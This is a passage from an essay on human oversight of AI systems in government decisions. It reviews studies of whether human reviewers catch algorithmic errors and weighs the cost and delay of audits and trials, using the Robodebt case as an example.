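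Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight they require. Green argues that oversight rules can make matters worse by making faulty systems appear safe. He would instead require agencies to publicly justify both an algorithm and the proposed form of oversight before adopting the algorithm.

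Human reviewers do sometimes catch a system's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff on an American child-welfare hotline, where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had information from the calls that the software lacked, and experience of making these decisions. An official who receives a summary from the same system that recommends the decision has neither advantage.

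A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that humans and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve decisions when humans were better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. Human oversight is therefore most useful when a system is less competent than its overseers, as in the case considered here, provided that the overseers recognize this, which is harder when the system is persuasive.

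### The price of checking

Checks take time, and delay can harm people just as errors can. If an AI system processes disability claims better than an overworked office, a four-year trial that uses it in only half the districts leaves the other half with worse service until the trial ends. Some decisions cannot wait. In an epidemic, a government might have to give a system powers that expire very soon and examine its decisions afterwards.

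The other objection is that checks protect the people already in charge. Officials whose jobs a system threatens have a reason to fail it, and they may demand standards that no minister has ever met. This suspicion is reasonable, and the best answer is to test the humans as well. An audit office can seal a minister's forecasts as easily as a machine's, and reviewers can judge both sets of decisions by the same standard without knowing who made them. If the officials do worse, they lose an argument for keeping the system out, though voters might still prefer human government.

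In the case of Robodebt, skipping checks seems to have cost more than making them would have, since independent legal advice in 2015 would have been very cheap compared with the net loss of A$565 million. But one notorious failure can't establish how much checking is worth its cost in general, because no royal commission investigates the good programmes that were abandoned during review.

The methods, however, require very different amounts of time and money. Sealing a forecast takes minutes and delays nothing, and auditors can sample decisions while the system keeps working. A randomised trial requires so much more that it is worth running only for a policy the government expects to keep for much longer than the trial lasts.
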